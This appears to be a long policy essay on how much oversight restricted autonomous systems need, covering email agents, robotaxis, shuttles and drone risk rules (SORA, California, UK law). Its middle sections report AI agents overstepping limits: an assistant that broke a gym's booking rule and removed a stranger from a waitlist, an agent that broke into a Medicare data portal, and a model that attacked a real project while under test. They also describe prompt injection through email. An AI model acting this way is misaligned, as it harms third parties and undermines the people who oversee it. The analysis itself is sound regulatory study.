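The simplest kind of harm comes from an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong price or date. Suppose an agent drafts 100 emails a day and two contain a serious error. An owner who catches 90% of the errors sends about one bad email per working week. After a few months of mostly good drafts, the same owner may start to skim and catch only half, which lets through about five a week. Harm has then risen fivefold although the agent's tools and error rate are unchanged, so a regulator who checked only the list of tools would miss the increase.

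Leaks of confidential information are harder for the owner to catch. The agent can read the whole inbox, so a reply to one client may include a figure from another client's confidential message. The owner can judge the draft's tone at a glance but may not recognise where a number came from. The operator can prevent such leaks by letting the agent read only the conversation it is answering, but this makes its replies less helpful.

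Strangers can also influence the drafts. Syed and colleagues explain that current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read, so a sender can write text that the model mistakes for a command. They cite a benchmark with 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent running GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model, so that rate shouldn't be applied to current ones. Anyone who knows the address can try to exploit this weakness by sending an email, and the owner can't block strangers without losing much of the point of having email.

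In all three cases, the agent's lack of a send tool helps a lot, because a manipulated draft does nothing until the owner sends it. If the agent could send messages itself, all ten of the week's serious errors would go out, and an attack could succeed without the owner sending anything.

The missing tool doesn't reduce the harm from messages the agent overlooks. If the owner stops opening messages and reads only the drafts, an urgent request may go unanswered because the agent wrote no draft for the owner to check.

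### Adding one tool

Safin and Balta describe a real deployment in which adding an email tool moved an agent from the third to the fourth of their five levels of agency. A public-sector organisation wanted the agent to sort incoming documents, summarise them and send each to the right department. The agent could already read case records through an existing system, which put it at the third level, read-only access. The email tool put it at the fourth, where an agent can make changes outside itself that are easy to reverse. The fifth level covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

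The developers also relaxed human review. The original design had an expert approve each email. As the sorting became more accurate, they dropped that step from the working system, and the agent now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence is low. This may well be sensible for internal post, where a department that receives the wrong document can pass it on. But the referral misses any mistake the agent makes with high confidence, and the document is sent without review, just as a car doesn't stop for a closed lane it fails to recognise.

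Safin and Balta treat the emails as reversible because their recipients can correct errors. The same tool would deserve a higher level if it sent medical letters to the public, because a correction cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger. A tool's name is therefore a weak guide to its risk, and the operator needs to specify who can receive its messages.

Tools that seem safe separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can only read email and draft replies can't use the password-reset links that often arrive in an inbox, but one that also has a web browser might use them to get into many of its owner's other accounts. The testing an agent needs can therefore grow much faster than its number of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and adding one more tool creates 20 new pairs. When a robotaxi company adds a street to its map, it has to check that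 street and a few junctions, so its testing grows roughly in proportion to its area.

Adding a tool to an agent is also easier than widening a vehicle's domain. An operator may be able to add a browser just by changing a setting, whereas a faster van needs better sensors and brakes.

### Effects that travel

A slow shuttle can injure only people near it, but a software agent's output can pass into other systems and keep causing harm after the agent has stopped.

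Suppose an office already has a program that sends everything in a shared drafts folder at 5 p.m. If the email agent saves its replies there, they go out without review, even though the agent has no send tool and has stayed within its limits. An inspector who tested the agent alone would miss this.

Safin and Balta's second deployment is an agent that helps people find public funding. It turns each programme's written criteria into rules a computer can apply, and stores them in a database without a human approving each one. The rules run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. This is a good precaution against faulty code, but it doesn't check whether the rules are correct. If the agent misreads one condition, the system could give the same wrong answer to every applicant the condition affects. The system does tell applicants when it can't determine their eligibility, but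 this helps only if it detects the uncertainty.

A rate cap does little about this, since writing one bad rule counts as one action. If other people or programs will reuse an agent's output, the operator needs to know who uses it and how to correct it everywhere.

### Limits as obstacles

Unlike a delivery van that reaches the edge of its area, a general-purpose agent with a goal might have a reason to look for a way around a boundary, because much of its usefulness comes from finding other ways to finish a task.

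ASD (2026) discusses an AI assistant that booked gym classes in Australia at its user's request. The gym's system limited how far ahead customers could book. Without the user's explicit approval, the assistant made changes to reserve classes beyond that limit and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't reverse. The harm was small, but the agent completed its task by breaking a domain restriction on when it could book.

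A much more serious case began on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the portal, a statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information.

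The research task didn't keep the agent to public sources, and the portal's barrier didn't keep it out. A list of approved websites might not have helped, because a site that publishes Medicare statistics would be an obvious choice for research on medical spending. The agent could have stayed on an approved site and still entered parts of it without permission, much as Waymo's cars entered closed lanes inside their mapped area.

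The agent was an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. According to OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the unauthorised access happened during training and evaluation. A rule that applies only after a product launches would therefore not have covered it. Similarly, California requires a permit to test a driverless car on public roads, because people nearby face the risk whether or not the car is on sale.

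The company was also slow to report the breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. By comparison, Nuro had to report any crash involving its exempt delivery vehicles within 24 hours.

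The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious attacks, so they weren't suited to identifying an incident like this one. It recommended that Australia consider compulsory AI safety reports with a deadline. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a dedicated regulator, which could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or don't report cyber incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

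In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also went beyond its intended limits during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so little prevented it from reaching real systems. The institute says in its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that no harm resulted.

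The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. A model can evidently describe a limit correctly and still cross it, so the operator can't rely on having explained it well. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave in ordinary use. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

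We can't estimate from these incidents how often ordinary agents break their limits, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models were running without their usual safeguards and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching a vast number of runs. But the incidents do show that an agent with a harmless task won't always keep to harmless methods.

### Ways of classing agents

Researchers have proposed several ways to classify agents by more informative criteria than their stated purpose. The email agent is a useful test of these classifications because adding a send tool clearly makes it riskier, and a good classification should reflect that.

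Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending the operational design domain from vehicles to AI systems generally. The developer would describe the application, the people involved, the system's components and interfaces, the groups it might harm and the assets at stake. An assessor would then look for hazards within that description and rate each by its likelihood and severity. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, and draws a parallel with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions.

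That argument is persuasive, and following it would make developers state what the human reviewer is supposed to catch. But some of the categories are hard to check while a system runs. Shakeri's motorway conditions were each either true or false, whereas fields such as "finance" and "journalism" have no clear boundary, and a question about a company's accounts could belong to either. Khlaaf also acknowledges that estimating how likely an AI system is to fail remains an open problem, so the risk rating may be much less precise than the description of the domain it is based on.

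Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) puts more weight on the agent's powers. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data access and autonomy in advance, and to decide where a person must approve its actions. An organisation following this advice would rightly ask whether the email agent needs to send anything.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose giving each agent a profile instead of a single class, with scores from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2 respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. The car can do more physical damage, but the language model can work in more fields, so listing all its operating conditions would be much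 harder.

The efficacy score combines the agent's power with its environment, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. The draft-only email agent's environment is mediated, since a person must send what it writes. An agent that moves money between bank accounts fits none of the three neatly. The scale also gives 0 to any agent that only observes, though one that can read confidential records could still pose a privacy risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides and note that new tools can change an agent's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. They suggest reassessing agents regularly, for each deployment.

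Engin and Hand (2025) go further in *Toward Adaptive Categories*. They argue that fixed tiers are no longer enough on their own, and would track how decision authority, autonomy and accountability shift between people and the system. This could show that the owner has gradually stopped reading drafts carefully, which a list of tools can't. Somebody would have to measure that change, perhaps by recording how often the owner edits a draft or how long it stays open before it is sent.

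In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose using a model's internal activity to estimate how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. An operator could then turn each trait up or down, and regulators could set maximum levels for different industries. They want one uniform framework, such as the EU AI Act's risk categories, to guide all the limits, whereas road speed limits can vary with the type and condition of the road.

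The approach is attractive because persistence seems to be part of what went wrong at the gym and the Medicare portal, and a list of tools doesn't measure it. A less persistent booking agent might have reported that the class wasn't open yet. But it might also give up when a website loads slowly, so operators would have a reason to turn its persistence back up. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet shown that the measurements work, and say that the approach needs testing across different fields and types of agent. The measurements also wouldn't reflect the email agent's new send tool, because the model would be the same.

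*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent takes without human involvement. The main concern is catastrophic risk from agents that plan far ahead. Existing rules often use training computation as a proxy for a model's danger, but an agent can also become more capable by computing for longer while it works. Osogami's basic rule is that an agent may take *T* consecutive actions if there is good evidence that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions have very low risk.

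The length of a sequence of actions is a good proxy for exposure to harm. If each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, a sequence of 10 has a 0.1% chance of causing any, while a sequence of 10,000 has a 63% chance. An inspector can also count actions in a log without understanding the agent's whole environment. Osogami's stronger point is that many actions that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, as the inbox and browser could be.

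However, the number of actions is little guide to the severity of harm. Osogami assumes that developers can identify and exclude individually harmful actions, which is doubtful when one action can be an email to 2,000 people. A regulator would also have to define where a sequence ends. Osogami objects to limits on running computation partly because one run can store results for another to use, and an agent could similarly leave notes for its next session. A company can also repeat the small step of getting *T* actions approved on the basis of *T* − 1 many times, like the 5 km/h increases in a van's speed limit.

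The proposals respond quite differently when the email agent gains its send tool and the owner stops reviewing drafts:

| Proposal | What it mainly measures | Likely change for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Conditions of use | The interface and the human's role change, but the application doesn't |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four properties of the agent | Autonomy and efficacy rise |
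| Safin and Balta | Agency and autonomy | Autonomy rises, while agency may stay at the fourth level |
| Boddy and Joseph | Traits of the model | Little or none |
| Osogami | Length of unsupervised action | It rises sharply |

Safin and Balta's fourth level includes both saved drafts and the internal emails in their first deployment, so their agency score might not change. None of these measures is as easy to read as a drone's weight, and nobody appears to have tested whether agents with higher scores cause more harm. For now, a regulator could use these measures to decide what to ask an operator, but they are too uncertain to determine how much oversight an agent needs.

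### How much access limits help

The best counterargument is that most agents don't need to be trustworthy if they can't reach anything important. An agent without a payment tool can't use one to spend money, however persistent or confused the model is. An operator can withhold the tool without measuring the model's traits or predicting its plans.

The 2026 incidents partly support this reply. The OpenAI agent couldn't have reached the Medicare portal if it had worked from saved copies of public web pages. The model in the UK institute's test couldn't have acted against a real project if the institute had kept the test off the internet. These cases are better evidence of what happens when a capable model has open access than of the failure of access limits.

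Such limits have drawbacks, though. An agent that researches medical spending from saved pages will miss new figures, and the UK institute would have learned less about how a model behaves with real access. Operators also depend on other people's barriers once they let an agent online. Services Australia's portal, for example, failed to keep non-public data private. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software may also find flaws in the software that confines it.

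The harm formula given at the start can show when this matters. Let r_in, the harm per hour inside the domain, be 1. For a software agent, r_out, the harm per hour outside it, might be 1,000, because a breach can spread to many people. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time outside the domain when confined by a written instruction, and 0.01% when confined by a limit built into its tools.

| Harm per hour outside the domain | Total with a written instruction | Total with a limit in the tools |
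|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,001 | 11 |

The numbers are invented. In the first row, the built-in limit removes 90% of the harm, and most of the rest comes from ordinary mistakes inside the domain. Most business agents, including the email agent, probably belong in this row. In the second row, the limit removes an even larger share, but breaches still cause about ten times as much harm as everything the agent does inside its domain. An agent that can run its own code on the open internet, or one with access to a power grid, may belong in the second row.

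A regulator could therefore reasonably require less of an agent with a few narrow tools, as long as the limits are built into those tools and the operator has to report any new tools. A strong limit is still worth having for an agent with wide access, but one breach in 10,000 hours could outweigh years of good behavior, and a short trial would probably not reveal it.

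## What should a restricted system have to show before oversight is relaxed?

A trial without failures can rule out frequent failures, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. A short calculation shows which failure rates a trial can rule out, and the result is discouraging for any system that operates in a small domain.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose harmful events happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

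e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system drives n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its event rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 50,000 miles without an event, the bound is 60 events per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 50,000 miles without an injury crash isn't enough to rule out a rate 15 times the human one. A system with five times the human rate would have about a 39% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

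Deaths are much rarer. The US rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

| Rate to rule out | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 60 injury crashes per million miles | 50,000 |
| 3.77 injury crashes per million miles | about 800,000 |
| 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | about 273 million |

The last figure is roughly the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles. A full year is a better guide than one quarter, though. The national rate also includes motorcycles, drunk drivers and every type of road, so it is only a rough standard for a robotaxi.

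Good systems could fail the test too. A system exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing 273 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human death rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. A regulator could allow one death and require about 58% more miles, but the test would then take even longer.

So no company can prove before launch that its vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers do. A regulator has to rely on events more frequent than deaths, tests of particular situations, or what happens after launch.

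### Why small domains produce evidence slowly

At 23,000 miles a year, a shuttle like Arlington's Milo would need 35 years without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. It would need nearly 12,000 years without a death to show the same for the national fatality rate. A narrow domain may well make the shuttle safer, but that safety is harder to demonstrate when the shuttle drives so few miles.

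Combining records from many sites would help only if the sites are alike, and the European shuttles in the SHOW project differed more than 150-fold in how often they braked hard. A record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. If an operator updates its driving software every few months, a strict regulator would restart the count each time, and a single shuttle would never build up a long record.

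A fleet can have a large total of clean miles but few in a particular condition. If it drives a million clean miles and 1% of them are at night in the rain, it has only 10,000 clean miles in those conditions. The upper bound on the event rate there is 300 per million miles, a hundred times the bound for the whole record. This matters when a company wants to move from a dry city to a wet one, because most of its miles are irrelevant to the new hazard.

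A fixed route lets a developer test a system many times on each street. A shuttle that drives 50,000 miles on a one-mile route passes every junction 50,000 times. If it never fails at a particular junction, its failure rate there is probably below one in 16,000 passes. A robotaxi fleet that spreads the same mileage evenly over 5,000 miles of city streets drives each street only ten times, and ten passes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. The shuttle's record is therefore much better evidence of how it handles hazards specific to a place, such as a hidden driveway.

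A shuttle's operating record is also poor evidence of how it handles temporary hazards. It might meet a burst water main only once in several years, so its operator has to stage one. The rule of three applies to trials as well as miles, so a vehicle that stops correctly at 300 staged lane closures probably fails at fewer than 1% of closures like those. Such tests take days rather than decades, and with software agents they can take minutes. But they cover only the hazards that somebody thought to stage, and a closure on a test track may be easier to interpret than a real one.

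### Credit in proportion to proof

European drone approvals offer the most developed method for granting lighter requirements in return for operating restrictions. An operator seeking to fly in the "specific" category usually carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The current version, 2.5, is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

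The safety target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours, whatever the size of the operation. A restriction changes how much the operator has to prove to meet that target.

The assessment starts with an intrinsic ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people below. These are the classes for smaller drones:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
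|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Below the first row, each row allows ten times as many people as the one above. Each column assumes that a crash endangers ten times as much ground as the column before, starting with 6.5, 65 and 650 square metres. Each extra point therefore means roughly ten times as many expected deaths per crash.

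Under SORA, a promise to fly slowly doesn't lower a drone's initial risk class. SORA uses the highest speed the designer says the drone can be commanded to reach, partly because a drone that has lost control may not keep to a lower one. The US low-speed vehicle class similarly depends on what the vehicle can do. A drone operator can get credit under SORA for limiting the speed at impact, but only at the next step and with evidence.

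That step subtracts points for mitigations according to their robustness, which combines integrity (how much the measure reduces risk) and assurance (how certain that reduction is). The lower of the two determines the credit. For low assurance, the operator only has to declare that the measure works. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as tests or analysis, and for high assurance the authority or a body it designates must verify the claim. An excellent parachute that nobody has tested properly has low robustness, which for a parachute earns no credit.

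### A delivery drone over a suburb

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a 20 kg drone that is 2.5 metres across and can reach 30 metres per second. The drone would fly beyond the pilot's sight over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre.

The drone belongs in the 3-metre column and the row for under 5,000 people, so its ground risk class is 6. A crash would endanger 65 square metres. At 3,000 people per million square metres, it would hit about 0.2 people on average if everyone were outdoors, and SORA assumes that most impacts are fatal.

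The company claims two mitigations, each of which lowers the ground risk class by one point. The first is shelter, since most people in a suburb are indoors and a drone under 25 kg generally can't break through a building. The second is a parachute, and the designer has evidence that it reduces the risk to people by about 90%. The final ground risk class is 4.

The company must also classify the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft, from *a* (hardly any encounters) to *d* (busy airspace). If the airspace starts in class *c*, the company can lower it to class *b* by posting observers who can see the drone and the surrounding sky and talk to the pilot.

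The ground and air classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. The table shows how each credit changes the proof that the authority expects of the drone's design, assuming air risk class *b*.

| Credits earned | Ground risk class | SAIL | Proof of the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Shelter | 5 | IV | Verification report from EASA |
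| Shelter and parachute | 4 | III | Statement from the designer |

The other evidence requirements also get lighter. SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error. The company must meet 15 of them at high robustness at SAIL V, but at SAIL III only the objective for sound operating procedures requires high robustness.

An operator who reduces one hazard gets no credit for it against another. If the airspace had stayed in class *c*, the operation would have been at SAIL IV even with a ground risk class of 1. This rule is better than relaxing all oversight for any low-speed vehicle, since a slow vehicle may still block fire engines or drive into a flood.

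Under SORA, the company must also plan for the drone escaping, by assessing the population within the distance it could fly in three minutes at full speed, here 5.4 km. If that area is suburban and contains no very large crowds, the company needs only low containment, meaning that the drone should leave its permitted airspace less than once per 1,000 flight hours, or that no single failure likely to occur in its lifetime could cause it to leave. The requirement is stricter at lower assurance levels, where the operator has proved less about its drone. For example, a similar drone next to a dense city would need medium containment at SAIL II but only low containment at SAIL III.

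SAIL III corresponds to about one loss of control per 1,000 hours. The two mitigations each remove about 90% of the danger, so a crash kills about 0.002 people on average. That gives about two deaths per million hours, which is twice the target but reasonably close for a method that works in steps of ten.

The shelter credit is the weakest part of the example. The company only has to declare that the credit applies, and that alone removes the need for a type certificate. The declaration is easy to check on a map, and the authority may ask for evidence. EASA cites research that people spend at most 10% of their time outdoors, but that is an average and could be badly wrong during a street fair in the suburb on a sunny afternoon. SORA also leaves out privacy, security and damage to critical infrastructure, so a low SAIL isn't a reason to relax rules on those.

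### Earning a wider domain in the air

SORA includes a way for operators to widen their domain. They can support a drone's reliability by testing it without a failure for 30 hours at SAIL I, 300 hours at SAIL II or 3,000 hours at SAIL III. The tests must cover the full range of intended conditions, including their limits. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of one failure per 1,000 hours.

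In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, it may be allowed to fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, if everything else stays the same. The population limit rises tenfold, but the operator has shown a failure rate ten times lower than it would have with the 300 hours for SAIL II, so expected deaths per hour needn't rise. Dongguan's draft rules for delivery vans don't match the evidence to the risk in this way. They allow much higher speeds and weights than Beijing's rules but require the same road test.

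The operator must also show that the more crowded area brings no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them through tests or analysis. This condition would be much harder to meet on a road. A drone that has lost control is mostly a falling object, so its size, its speed and the number of people below largely determine the harm. A robotaxi that misreads a lane closure is still driving, and the outcome depends on what it does next. Regulators could copy SORA's structure for road vehicles, but they would need different evidence to set its numerical values.

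The authority may let small operators combine their flight hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. One drone flying eight hours a day needs just over a year to reach 3,000 hours, while ten operators with one equivalent drone each could reach that total together in under six weeks.

Test hours stop being a practical way to show reliability for riskier flights. SAIL IV calls for less than one loss of control per 10,000 hours, and supporting that claim would take 30,000 test hours without one. EASA doesn't consider this approach feasible at SAIL IV or above, so it relies on verifying the design instead.

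### California's test miles

California requires developers of driverless vehicles to test them over a fixed distance before applying to deploy them. Under the rules it approved on 28 April 2026, a company tests first with a safety driver and then without one, and must complete 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). It must also submit a safety case covering the hardware, the software and its operations.

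If all the miles were free of injury crashes, the two phases would support these upper bounds:

| Vehicle | Miles in both phases | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 100,000 | 30 injury crashes |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 3 injury crashes |

The true bounds are weaker, because a safety driver may have prevented some crashes in the first phase. The driverless phase alone gives bounds of 60 and 6. The requirement is long enough to provide some evidence about injury crashes for heavy vehicles, but for light vehicles it can reveal only a very unsafe system, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

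A flat mileage requirement also takes some companies much longer to meet than others. A fleet of 100 robotaxis that each drive 100 miles a day finishes a 50,000-mile phase in five days, while a single shuttle covering 23,000 miles a year needs more than two years. Yet the robotaxis may pass each street only a few times, while the shuttle passes its own streets tens of thousands of times. So the requirement is slowest for the operator whose domain is easiest to cover. California could instead require a minimum number of passes through each difficult junction, at busy and quiet hours, and a minimum number of staged hazards. A shuttle could meet that requirement sooner, and a citywide fleet would have to do far more.

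California has moved some of its checks from approval to monitoring. An earlier draft of its rules would have made developers of heavy trucks list every route and local road they meant to use. Companies objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain, and the California DMV agreed. It now relies on the safety case, operating data that companies send monthly or quarterly, and its power to demand information about particular incidents.

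The department has also stopped asking companies to report every time their automated system disengages, because many of those reports described routine or precautionary takeovers. Companies now report when a test driver has to take over after a malfunction. This is a sensible way to lighten monitoring, since the old counts partly measured how cautious the test drivers were. But it gives companies more discretion over what counts as a malfunction.

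### Named places and circumstances in Britain

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the government can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government judges this for the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle will travel by itself, and the authorisation must name them. The law firm CMS's analysis, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, gives the example of a motorway in daylight.

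The government must frame its safety principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is the same everywhere, but a developer that asks to operate only on one motorway in daylight has fewer situations in which to show that its vehicles meet it.

The Act also guards against gradual widening. The government can vary an authorisation only if it could have granted the new version from scratch. If a company asks to add dusk, then night, then night in the rain, the government has to consider each resulting domain as a whole, not just the latest addition.

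The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle commits a traffic offence or fails the test in any listed place or circumstance. It can also suspend or temporarily change the authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem. Regulations can require the company to collect and share data.

Most of this isn't yet in operation. The part of the Act on authorisation was still not in force in June 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. The government can't authorise any vehicle until its statement of safety principles takes effect, and the government consulted on a draft of that statement from June to September 2026.

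A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). By early September nobody had used it. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that the British company Wayve's cars carry Uber passengers under private-hire rules, which require a human driver. Companies that do apply for a permit will be judged on more than crash rates, since the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services among its criteria for consenting to a service.

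Britain plans to deal with the shortage of statistical evidence by assessing behavior. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft principles and proposes to judge how well a vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts with other road users and adapts to conditions. One principle covers staying within the limits of the authorisation. Government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human drivers, initially to assess commercial pilot schemes.

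This is practical, because an examiner can observe in a day how a car treats cyclists, whereas a crash rate takes years to measure. But the department assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers in the assessment, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is uncertain, because a car that completes 20 test drives without a serious fault could still have a true rate as high as one serious fault in every seven drives. Examiners of human drivers can accept a short test partly because they know a lot about how people who pass it go on to drive, but a new automated system has no such history. The Act does require the government to assess the fleet's performance every year, which could show whether the assumption holds.

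The Department for Transport decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent", arguing that it would be hard to define and would delay the safety benefits of automated vehicles. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that don't get tired. If the department is right about the benefits, a long delay would also lead to deaths.

### Relief so that small operators can start

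One view is that a company operating in a narrow domain should get a real reduction in duties, because otherwise only large companies can afford to start. Suppose approval, monitoring and reporting cost $500,000 a year regardless of fleet size. That is about $110 per car for a fleet the size of Waymo's, which has nearly 4,500 cars. A town with one shuttle would have to pay the full amount for that vehicle, and would probably never start the service.

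The best argument for relaxing oversight is that a small operation can do only limited harm while people learn from it. At Milo's mileage, a shuttle with ten times the injury crash rate of human drivers would have about 0.9 injury crashes a year, compared with 0.09 for human drivers. That is one extra injury crash about every 15 months. A regulator might accept this for a year or two if the alternative were to learn nothing.

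Someone crossing in front of the shuttle faces ten times the usual risk, however few shuttles there are. If enough operators qualify for relief to put a thousand such shuttles on the road, they would cause nearly 800 extra injury crashes a year. And if the relief includes an exemption from reporting, nobody may notice the added danger. Even a shuttle this unsafe would have about a 42% chance of getting through a year without an injury crash, and its operator could then cite that year as a reason for further relief.

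California's 2026 rules define a separate class of low-speed autonomous vehicles for places such as campuses and business parks, so that the state can regulate them according to what they can do. Whether that is wise depends on which duties the state reduces. A cap on the number of vehicles and an end date would limit the total harm, and the end date would also keep a concession meant for beginners from becoming permanent.

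### Equal duties for everyone

The opposite view is that every operator should have the same duties, because an injury is just as serious when a small company causes it. Equal duties also remove the incentive to design or describe a product so that it qualifies for lighter oversight, and they produce comparable records that a regulator can use to check whether restricted systems are safer.

This argument strongly supports equal reporting and an equal safety standard, but only weakly supports equal tests. Testing at a motorway junction is of little use for a shuttle that never leaves a one-mile route. California's mileage rule shows that the same requirement can take one company days to meet and another years, so identical requirements aren't necessarily fair or informative.

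If restricted systems have the same duties as unrestricted ones, some useful services won't exist. People who would have taken the shuttle may drive instead, and human drivers also crash. Fewer companies would enter the market, so regulators would have to rely on evidence from a few large fleets, and that evidence may not apply to other fleets.

Under both SORA and the UK Act, every operator must meet the same standard, but the amount of evidence required depends on what the operation could do. This approach meets the main objection to lighter oversight, provided the regulator checks that the restriction is real.

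### Lighter approval, full monitoring

A third approach is to require less proof before launch but keep monitoring, incident reporting and the power to restrict or stop the service afterwards. The rule of three implies that no feasible trial can establish a rate of serious harm, so a regulator that demands such proof delays the launch without gaining certainty. The regulator may learn more from a cautious launch with good data, and it can narrow the domain if problems appear, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving.

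How quickly monitoring detects an unsafe fleet depends on the fleet's size. A fleet of 20 shuttles that together drive 460,000 miles a year would average about 0.4 injury crashes every three months at the human rate, and about 4.3 at ten times that rate. If the regulator reviews the service whenever it has three or more injury crashes in three months, it has about an 81% chance of catching a fleet with the higher rate in any such period, and about a 1% chance of reviewing a fleet that crashes at the human rate.

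The same rule would almost never detect a single bad shuttle, because such a shuttle averages one injury crash every 14 months. The regulator would have to combine reports from every operator that uses the same vehicle and software, as European authorities may do with drone hours. It could also ask for data on frequent events, such as hard braking or missed stops. The manufacturer could send most of this data automatically for all its customers, which would spread the cost and remove much of the burden on small operators.

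The main drawback is that the public bears the risk while the regulator learns. In the example, about four or more people may be hurt before the review begins. The approach also assumes that the regulator has enough staff to read the reports and enough independence to act on them. Restricting a service gets harder once commuters depend on it and a company has invested in it, so the regulator needs to state in advance what will trigger a restriction.

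Lighter approval also works poorly when failures are rare and very severe. Even at ten times the national death rate, the 20 shuttles would average one death in about 20 years, so counting deaths would give no useful warning. For a heavy truck, or a software agent that could disrupt a power grid, the first reported incident might be the disaster that oversight was meant to prevent. The operator of such a system has to provide strong evidence before launch, as SORA requires at its upper levels, even if the system will operate in only one place.
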